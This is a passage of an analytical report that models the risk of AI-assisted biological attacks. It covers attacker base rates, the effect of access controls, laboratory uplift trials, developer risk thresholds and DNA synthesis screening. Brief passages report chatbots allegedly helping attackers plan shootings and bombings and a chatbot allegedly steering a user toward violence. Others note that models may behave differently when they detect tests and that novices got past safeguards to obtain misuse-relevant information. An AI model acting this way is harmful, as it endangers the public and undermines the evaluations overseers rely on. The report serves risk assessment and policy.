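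Montague (2023), in a reply, says Sandberg and Nelson concluded that biohackers and disgruntled students, as a class, make up most of the danger. This is almost the opposite of what they concluded, and in their model it is true only when there are few steps. Montague is right that one very hard step could change the answer, as Sandberg and Nelson had already pointed out.

Righetti's figures follow the same pattern. PhDs account for most of the baseline risk, but STEM graduates overtake them once AI makes the laboratory stage easier. However, Righetti gives each group its own rate of intent, whereas the risk chain starts with actors who already want to attack, so it can't be used to estimate how many people of each kind would try. If governments were a thousand times less likely than individuals to want a pandemic, the ranking could reverse again.

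### Plots in which the attacker used AI

Since 2025, some attackers have consulted chatbots. In January of that year, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and officials said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. In May, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. Federal authorities said records from an AI chat program showed that he had researched explosives, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025).

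Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT in April 2026 over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. He alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman on when and where to find the most people on campus, as Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026) reports. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible and says it gave the police information about an account it linked to the suspect.

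The largest count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. That is roughly six a year among about a billion people, or 0.006 per million. The attacks described above involved guns and explosives, not biological or chemical weapons. Even so, the rate for known AI-assisted plots of every kind is only a fifth of the rate at which STEM graduates try to make a virus in Righetti's model. Including secret plots would narrow the gap, but the comparison is another reason to think his rate is high.

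The cases show that some people who intend to kill strangers turn to ordinary chatbots for help, but they can't show whether AI has increased the number of attacks. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will too, so the number of AI-involved plots will rise even if the total number of plots stays the same. Chat logs also make attackers' research unusually easy for investigators to find. To detect a change in the attempt rate, researchers would need the total number of comparable plots before and after chatbots became common. To measure uplift, they would also need some idea of what the attackers would have managed with a search engine.

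One disputed case raises the possibility that a chatbot could create the intent to attack. Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini convinced him of a vast conspiracy and, in September 2025, sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared, and he later killed himself. Google described the conversations as part of a lengthy role-play, according to The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*. If the allegation is true, historical reference classes would not include attackers of this kind. It is unclear whether someone in that state would also do a month of difficult laboratory work.

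### Why past attempts are so rare

Almost no one has tried to cause an epidemic. This may be because very few people want to, or because more people want to but don't try because they expect to fail. In the first case, AI that makes an attack easier raises the chance that each attempt succeeds but leaves the number of attempts about the same. In the second, it also increases the number of attempts.

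There is decent evidence that few people want to carry out such an attack. Most terrorists are not trying to kill as many people as possible, and a disease that spreads could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project in which life scientists mostly rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that many of the tools had been available for years and that the anthrax letters were still the only large-scale misuse of research.

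But difficulty clearly deters people too. Lone attackers usually choose simple plots, though they may also worry less than organisations about killing their own side, since they have fewer allies. According to some of Righetti's sources, Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been within their reach. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy describes two obstacles, an inherited cultural prohibition on using biology as a weapon and the need for practical skills that people have mostly had to learn through something like an apprenticeship.

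The best test of these rates is the behaviour of people who already have the skills. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, today's 150,000 biology PhDs would make about one attempt every 22 years. At 3 per million, the top of Righetti's range, they would have made about eleven in the past 25 years. Public records show far fewer, so either almost all such attempts stay hidden or the top of the range is too high. This favours the view that few people want to attack, at least among experts. But experts have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice, and the years of training may have put off anyone who wanted only a weapon. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about people who would gain the ability from AI without the training, career or colleagues.

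## Access to a model and the uplift it gives

AI can help attackers only if they can use a capable model, so access comes before uplift in the chain. Righetti's model has no separate access step, and its AI scenarios in effect give everyone the same access.

### Release conditions

Anterola and colleagues do model access, although only for cyberattacks. They estimate the yearly harm that an AI model would add if anyone could use it through a public interface. They then multiply that harm by an exposure multiplier for the release condition, meaning how the developer makes the model available. The public interface has a multiplier of 1. For each type of attacker, the multiplier is

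s = A × C × T × D + L

where A stands for attackers' access to the model, C for how much of its capability remains under the safeguards, T for how heavily attackers can use it, D for the provider's failure to detect misuse, and L for leakage, such as theft of the model.

| Release condition | Multiplier, least skilled attackers | Multiplier, most skilled attackers | Added cyber harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
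| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

An open-weight model has a multiplier above 1 because anyone can download, copy and modify it. Vetting works best against unskilled attackers, who rarely pass identity checks, and less well against states, whose operatives can pose as legitimate customers.

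None of these multipliers was measured. The paper calls them "uncited author priors", so the 120-fold gap in harm between filtered and vetted access is an assumption. The formula is more useful for setting a target. To keep this model's added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and an independent auditor could try to check whether they do.

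In a biological chain, the multiplier could scale the final result but couldn't serve as the access step, because it can equal 2 and a conditional probability can't exceed 1. In the formula, C also affects how much help the attacker gets, which belongs to uplift, and D overlaps with the chance that nobody detects the attempt. A modeller who included the full multiplier as well as those steps could count the same safeguard twice.

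Vetting would also restrict some biological attackers more than others. A biology PhD has a plausible reason to ask for a model's full biological capabilities, and most other people don't. In the hand calculation of Scenario A, AI adds about 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If vetting left PhDs with half their exposure and everyone else with 1% of theirs (both invented figures), the increase would fall to about 0.07 points, with PhDs accounting for about 85% of it.

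### Access changes with time

Developers put the strictest safeguards on their most capable models. By April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI were both treating leading models as if they had reached the lower of each company's two biological thresholds, which calls for stronger protection. Such models refuse many dangerous requests, and developers can add classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content. Open-weight models reach similar capabilities some months later. Once people have downloaded one, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards.

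The access factor for a given level of capability therefore rises with time. Suppose that only 5% of would-be attackers could get full help from a guarded model, but all of them could once an open-weight model caught up. Average access over the first two years would be about 76% if the lag were six months and 53% if it were a year. Over five years, the averages would be 91% and 81%, so the length of the lag matters much less to a long-run estimate than to a forecast for next year. The relevant lag is the one for help with biology, which may be longer or shorter than the lag on general benchmarks.

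Restricting a closed model removes very little risk if an equally capable open-weight model exists. The exposure multiplier doesn't capture this effect, because it compares ways of releasing a single model.

Safeguards can also fail. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several mid-2025 models, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. This figure is self-reported by people answering test questions, so it isn't the failure rate an attacker would face. A modeller would need to know what share of attackers get useful help over months of trying. Anterola and colleagues list the failure rates that an audit would have to collect for cyber and warn that some may not be publicly available.

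### Uplift compared with what

Studies usually measure uplift against a person who has the internet but no AI. If a share p₀ of novices succeed with the internet alone and a share p₁ succeed with both the internet and AI, an analyst can report uplift as the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁/p₀.

When the steps are multiplied, the effect of raising one step's probability depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. A rise from 1% to 11% and a rise from 50% to 60% are both gains of 10 percentage points, but the first multiplies the group's risk by 11 and the second by 1.2. A threshold in percentage points is therefore a poor guide to risk unless it comes with a baseline.

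Studies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Righetti would give his control group AI systems from about 2023. Most trials give the control group the internet without AI, which is becoming unrealistic now that search engines offer AI summaries. Better tools in the comparison group make the measured uplift smaller, even if the attacker's final chance of success is the same.

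### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on laboratory uplift comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices access to a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and 81% were undergraduates. The team assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

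Participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The team registered that outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

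Four of 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in AI's favour at least that large about 6% of the time. A test that also allowed for AI lowering the success rate would roughly double that figure. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, and this gap was statistically significant. AI users also finished this task about six days sooner.

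Because so few people completed the main outcome, the team pooled all five tasks in an analysis that it chose after seeing the data. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. AI users also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend without statistical significance, which seems fair.

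The team's own model gives an uplift of 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing the whole sequence of three core tasks. Applying the 1.4 to each task in turn would give 2.9. The two estimates measure slightly different things, since the 1.4 is a prediction for a new task and the 1.3 is for the three in the trial. But an average uplift from one study can grow quickly when it is multiplied at every step.

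### Why a null result leaves so much open

Only nine people completed the core tasks. If three more AI users had done so, the ratio would have been 1.4 instead of 0.8. The team had planned for far more successes, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. Because such a trial would miss a near-doubling of the success rate almost two times in three, its finding of no significant difference is far from showing that there was no difference.

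The trial is more informative about an effect as large as the one in Scenario A, which assumes that AI raises laboratory success among STEM graduates from 1% to 11%. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes a 10-point gain on these tasks. This is decent evidence against uplift on that scale from mid-2025 models. It doesn't refute the scenario, because Righetti, who is also one of the trial's senior authors, meant it for future systems.

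The percentages don't transfer well between the trial and the model. The trial supplied a laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately, so its 6.6% applies to an easier job than the model's 1%. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project. But participants had only 156 hours and weren't allowed to study at home, limits that a determined attacker wouldn't face.

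The ratio is better suited to carrying over. In the hand calculation of Righetti's model, multiplying laboratory success by 1.4 for everyone without a PhD raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 0.20%. Multiplying by 2.62, the top of the interval, raises it to 0.26% instead. Scenario A's laboratory gains for the same people would raise it to 0.69%, not counting any change in how many people try.

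Even the ratio may understate how much AI could help with harder tasks. In the cell task, 55% succeeded without AI, so AI could have multiplied the success rate by at most about 1.8. For a task that only 1% can do without AI, that limit would be 100.

### What forecasters expected

The trial's results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. This is a small reason for caution about models that rely on experts to estimate laboratory success, although the differences between the groups could be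 noise.

The same people estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the trial's results. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate to 0.7%, a little more than twice the original forecast.

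In Righetti's model, as in the forecasts, five times the success in the laboratory only roughly doubles the risk. If AI multiplied laboratory success by five for everyone without a PhD, the hand calculation would rise from 0.17% to 0.38%, because the experts' share of the risk would not change. The close match with the forecasts is partly coincidence, since the forecasts also cover laboratory accidents.

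After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of AI users to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 11% matches Scenario A's figure only by coincidence, because it refers to the trial's easier tasks and starts from a baseline of 6.6%.

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published yet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees without laboratory experience tried a simpler task with bacteria. The pilot had only about ten participants, too few to estimate a ratio with any precision.

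Models have improved since then. Anterola and colleagues collect scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions on which experts average about 22%. Claude Opus 4, which participants in the trial could use, scores about 35%, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores about 52%. Nobody knows how much of that gain would carry over to laboratory work.

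This delay is a general problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a 2025 roundtable where one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

### The dispute over tacit skill

An older argument about tacit knowledge underlies these numbers. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If making a virus depends mostly on such skill, a model that supplies text should add little.

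In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that information is an early part of the chain and that an attacker still needs training, equipment and materials. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They also found little sign of uplift in the studies that compared AI with the internet. In the best known of these, the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 45 people to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. The OpenAI study behind Walsh's simulation also found no significant improvement with AI.

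Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) write in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the skill is hard to get because living organisms change and respond to their surroundings unpredictably. People learn to handle them through long trial and error. They consider getting this skill a greater barrier than obtaining the material. If the work were simple, they argue, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded at it.

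The history strongly supports both articles, but it describes people who worked without AI. The articles also date from 2024, before the models in the laboratory trial existed. The planning studies, like that trial, were small and could easily have missed a real effect.

The opposing evidence comes mainly from tests on a computer. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. These questions were meant to test practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. If a model can answer them, at least some of the supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words.

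Zhang and colleagues then tested whether novices could use such answers. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using all the help available.

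This study is unusually comparable to the laboratory trial because both gave novices models from the same generation. The uplift was about fourfold for accuracy on questions answered at a computer and about 1.4-fold per task for success in the laboratory. These are different quantities, but anyone who had used the fourfold figure for the laboratory step would probably have overstated what those models could do.

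That result seems to support the sceptics, but the details are mixed. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Novices found assembling DNA harder than expected. The AI models often made plain factual errors on that task, producing wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials, and novices often couldn't tell. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

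Better models might stop making mistakes of that kind. Lack of hands-on skill was still part of the problem, since both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because videos could show them what to do. Heavier AI use didn't predict success with cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might have got more out of the same models.

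This dispute makes a large difference to estimates of laboratory success. Earlier estimates ranged from 0 to 5% for novices and from 55 to 75% for highly skilled people. Righetti uses 1% for STEM graduates and 20% for biology PhDs. His PhD figure is much lower than the earlier estimates for highly skilled people, probably in part because it averages over people who give up early. In Scenario A, AI closes about half of the gap between his two groups, while an uplift of 1.4 would close about 2% of it.

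### What developers report

Anterola and colleagues compare how AI developers define dangerous uplift. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that meaningfully help novices create known threats. Google DeepMind has a single threshold, for models that help actors with low to medium resources cause harm on a severe scale.

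Anthropic provisionally declared in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower threshold, and it kept that status for Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High level but treated the model as High anyway, and later did the same with GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

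A modeller can't convert these declarations into a probability. The companies made the first two as precautions, because they could not confidently rule the capability out. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model, that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold. But the declarations do show that the developers, who can run tests that outsiders can't, no longer consider the risk negligible.

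In Anthropic's tests with experts, people using Claude Opus 4 produced protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of the comparison group. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the dip could both be chance. Some models also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, which could lower the scores.

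Doubling a plan's score doesn't necessarily double its chance of success, because a plan can improve in most respects and still contain one mistake that makes it fail. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported "no single plan judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed". A higher score for a plan that is still likely to fail might add almost nothing to the probability estimated by multiplying the steps.

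### From evidence to a number

Each kind of evidence can fill in a different part of the uplift factor.

| Evidence | What it can supply | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How fast the models' knowledge is improving, and whether a lack of information is still an obstacle | A probability that a person succeeds |
| Planning exercise | Whether AI improves written plans, compared with the internet alone | Whether anyone could carry the plans out |
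| Laboratory trial | A ratio of success rates, with an interval, for given people, tasks and models | The effect of newer models, or of a year's work without a ready-made laboratory |
| Developer's threshold | A sign that a company can't rule out serious uplift, and often a reason for it to tighten access | The size of the uplift |

The laboratory trial is the natural starting point because it is the only source of a ratio that can be used directly in the chain. For novices with mid-2025 models, that ratio is about 1.4, with a range from somewhat below 1 to about 2.6. Benchmark trends are a reason to raise the estimate for current models and to widen the range, mostly at the top. How far to raise it is a matter of judgement, because no study has tracked both benchmark scores and laboratory success across several generations of models.

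The ratio applies only to novices, whereas biology PhDs account for most of the risk in Righetti's baseline. Scenario A doubles the PhDs' laboratory success, which on its own would add 0.12 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, about five times what a 1.4-fold uplift for everyone else would add. Anthropic's ratios of 1.8 and 2.0 are close to a doubling, but they measure the quality of protocols rather than laboratory success. The current estimate depends more on how much AI helps experienced people in the laboratory than on anything the novice trial measured, and there seems to be no randomised laboratory trial of that effect.

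## Materials, screening and dissemination

Succeeding in a working laboratory is only part of an attack. The participants in Active Site's trial did not have to buy materials, equip a laboratory, hide what they were doing or release anything. Righetti accounts for these problems with his separate factor for operational success. Without that factor, a modeller who used a trial's success rate in the chain would overestimate how many people could carry out an attack.

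Estimating the two factors separately also allows for AI affecting them by different amounts, since an AI model could be good at troubleshooting experiments but poor at planning an operation. Batalis further divides the physical part of an attack into acquiring materials, handling them, release and spread. Different safeguards act on each of these steps, so an estimate that merges them can't be used to work out the value of any one safeguard.

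### How many capable people would get through

No direct data on operational success exist, so Righetti compares several rough estimates. The simplest splits the factor into four tasks: acquiring the DNA, equipping a sterile laboratory, avoiding law enforcement and dispersing the virus. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, a method from industrial safety, puts people's failure rate on new and complex tasks at about 30%. If the four tasks are independent and each has that failure rate, the chance of completing all of them is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

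Righetti calls this calculation naive, and it has two problems. The 30% is the chance of failing a task on a single try, but an attacker may have months to try again. With two independent tries at every task except avoiding the police, the result would be 0.91³ × 0.7, or 53%. The calculation also treats the tasks as equally hard, although he rates acquiring the DNA as medium difficulty, equipping the laboratory as low, and the other two as low to medium.

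Records of past attempts give similar figures. The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database covers terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Attempts | Number that succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 263 of 581 | 45% |
| By individuals | 21 of 82 | 26% |
| To obtain biological agents | 26 of 130 | 20% |
| By individuals, to obtain biological agents | 10 of 48 | 21% |

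Subtracting the last row from the one above it leaves 16 successes in 82 attempts by everyone else who sought biological agents, also 20%, so individuals did no worse than groups. The success rate for all other weapons was 53%, so the low figure seems to come more from the difficulty of biology than from working alone. But with only 48 cases, sampling error alone gives the individuals' success rate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 34%.

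The records are also biased in both directions. As with the attempt rate, they tend to miss people who try quietly and give up, and here that makes the success rate look too high. If the database had missed half the failures by individuals seeking biological agents, the true rate would be 12%, not 21%. But Righetti points out that many of these people wanted closely monitored substances, which may be harder to get than general laboratory equipment.

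The database also records whether people obtained a weapon, not whether they released it, so its rate is too high as an estimate of operational success. But some of the people who failed to obtain one probably lacked the skill to make it, and the model already counts that failure under laboratory success, so counting it again makes the rate too low. Nobody knows which error is larger.

The acquisition rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In a 2001 review, Seth Carus counted 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, and eight of them acquired one. This rate of 57% is nearly three times the database's rate for biological agents, and Righetti considers Carus's figure an overestimate.

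Evidence about secrecy comes mostly from attacks with guns and bombs. Schuurman and colleagues (2018) found that 26% of lone attackers revealed specific intentions beforehand, and Ellis and colleagues (2016) found that 21% shared some details of the plan. If every such leak ended the plot, 74 to 79% of attackers would still keep the plot secret. Smith and colleagues (2015) found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. Someone working alone may therefore avoid detection fairly easily, although it is unclear how much these attackers did during that time that anyone could have noticed.

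Other records suggest poor planning. According to the Global Terrorism Database, only about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11% of those in the United States kill anyone. Some attackers don't intend to kill, so these shares understate how often attackers achieve their aims.

Righetti's baseline uses 67% for biology PhDs and 33% for everyone else. These values are higher than the 20 to 25% from the sub-model and the database because he raises the estimates for people who have already passed the laboratory step. No data establish how large that adjustment should be. Using 33% instead of 24% raises the estimated risk from people without PhDs by more than a third.

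### Who has to screen

DNA gets more attention than other materials because an order for it shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is. Suppliers that screen orders compare them with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. US companies have done this voluntarily since the mid-2000s, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

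Under a framework the US government issued in April 2024, recipients of federal life-sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. A presidential order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government web page.

The replacement came on November 5, 2026. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, explains the main changes. Suppliers used to certify themselves, but now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify screening systems and test the performance of both systems and suppliers. Suppliers must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose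 federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so it should have little influence on a risk estimate for the coming year.

The federal screening framework still applies only to buyers with federal funding. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders. Congress had not passed it or a similar House bill by mid-November. A California bill, AB 1864, would set similar rules within the state.

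Elsewhere, governments have announced more measures than they have put into effect. The table uses information from *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy paper published in June 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, and updates the entry for the United States. The shares refer to about 200 companies worldwide that sell DNA long enough to contain a gene.

| Jurisdiction | Share of suppliers | Position on screening |
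|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | Leading suppliers have improved their biosecurity |
| United States | 25% | Required for federally funded buyers; wider bills pending |
| European Union | 11% | The Biotech Act includes screening; no mandate in effect in June |
| United Kingdom | not given | The government has made mandatory screening a priority |
| New Zealand | not given | The government has introduced legislation |

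US rules can influence suppliers that US law doesn't cover. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty.

The number of DNA suppliers that screen orders today is hard to establish. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from a US policy group, cites expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, but the share of suppliers that don't screen could be very different. As a hypothetical example, if ten of 200 suppliers handled 80% of orders and were the only ones to screen, 80% of orders would be screened by only 5% of suppliers. The share of unscreened orders reflects an average customer's chance of avoiding screening, but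 an attacker has reason to choose a supplier that doesn't screen.

IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and says that voluntary action has fallen far short of what is needed. Screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can win customers from one that doesn't. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, makes the same argument in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and wants Congress to make screening compulsory. So do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who signed an open letter on the subject in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

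### How screening changes the product

Screening lowers the probability that an attacker obtains the materials, given success at the earlier steps. If screening catches 90% of the dangerous orders it checks, this probability may still be above 0.1, and the overall risk may fall by less than 90%. Some orders may not be screened, and an attacker who fails once may try again.

Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen and *d* the share of dangerous orders that those suppliers catch. An attacker who picks a supplier at random is blocked with probability *b* = *c* × *d*. With 80% coverage and 90% detection, *b* is 0.72, so 28% of first attempts succeed. Now let *r* be the chance that a blocked attacker stops for good, because of an arrest or loss of nerve. Everyone else tries again with the same odds. The chance of eventually obtaining the material is then

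P = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *b*(1 − *r*))

The table uses illustrative values of 90% for detection and 50% for *r* to show how coverage matters. In the last column, half of attackers know which suppliers don't screen, and those attackers always succeed unless every supplier screens.

| Suppliers that screen | P if no attacker knows who screens | P if half of attackers know |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
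| 20% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 71% | 85% |
| 80% | 44% | 72% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

At 80% coverage, a 90% detection rate cuts the risk by a little over half if attackers are ignorant, and by just over a quarter if half of them are informed. If blocked attackers never stopped, *r* would be zero and P would be 100% in every row, because screening would only delay them. The formula probably overstates the risk at full coverage, because it treats each try as independent, when a screening system that catches an order once is likely to catch a similar one again.

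IFP reports a more detailed model of this kind, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. The model also accounts for attackers who never place an order because they fear getting caught. In it, raising coverage from 10 to 20% made almost no difference, but the benefit grew quickly once coverage passed 50 to 60%. IFP shares the model only on request, and the public description doesn't show how much the result depends on the inputs. Some of the people who worked on the paper are employed by Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening.

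IFP uses LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars, as an example of how partial coverage can work. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison fits poorly with the model's own result that low coverage achieves almost nothing. Car thieves steal repeatedly, so even a small risk per theft adds up, while someone planning a single attack needs to succeed only once. One tracked car can also lead police to a whole theft operation.

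A screening rule can affect other parts of the chain besides access to materials. Fear of being reported may reduce the attempt rate, and a report to the police raises the chance that they stop the attacker later. A modeller should include all three effects, but must not use the same arrests to lower both the materials factor and the evasion factor.

If the 0.7 for acquiring DNA in the four-task estimate describes today's situation, better screening that lowered it to the table's 0.44 would cut the chance of operational success from 24% to 15%. The same proportional cut, applied to every group in the hand calculation of Righetti's model, would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to about 0.11%. These rough estimates hold only if attackers have no other way to get what they need. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University doubts that they would be so limited, and calls screening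 one tool among many, in Wang (王, 2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper article on the new US policy.

The evidence for *d* is thin. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, so detection rates have to come from tests in which researchers place suspicious orders. IFP says that several unpublished tests found current screening inadequate. The rate can also fall as technology changes, so a fixed rate is a poor assumption for a forecast several years ahead. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio write that advances in AI agents over the previous six months may mean many screening systems need updates to remain adequate. They are developing such updates, but accept that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped.

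### Release and spread

Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of how hard the later steps can be. The cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, far more than a lone attacker could afford. Righetti reports that its attempt to produce a biological agent may have failed because its equipment wasn't sterile, and that its attempts to spray the agent failed too.

These failures are limited evidence about dissemination, because the dissemination factor is the chance of success for someone who already has a working agent. If the cult's material was defective, spraying it would have failed however good the delivery was. The case would then support a low probability for production but provide little evidence about release. It is also one group's experience from three decades ago.

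What counts as successful dissemination depends on whether the agent spreads between people. If it doesn't, only people the attacker exposes directly can die, so the attacker needs enough material of good enough quality and has to deliver it to a great many people. If the casualty threshold is high, the probability of success at this step is very small, even for an attacker who has completed every earlier step.

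Most victims of a contagious agent catch it from other people, so the important number is how many others each case infects on average. If that average is 0.5, each initial case leads to two cases in total, including itself. At 0.9 it leads to ten. The outbreak dies out in both situations. Above 1, it can keep growing until immunity, medicine or changes in behaviour stop it. Delivery is easier for the attacker than with an agent that doesn't spread, but the attacker has much less control over the result, and the main uncertainty is whether the outbreak takes off rather than whether delivery works.

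Righetti's model counts the initial release as part of operational success and the start of an epidemic as escalation. Experts he interviewed disagreed about how difficult release would be. Some thought keeping a virus intact long enough to infect anyone would be a real obstacle, while others strongly denied that it would add much difficulty, partly because an attacker could try more than once.

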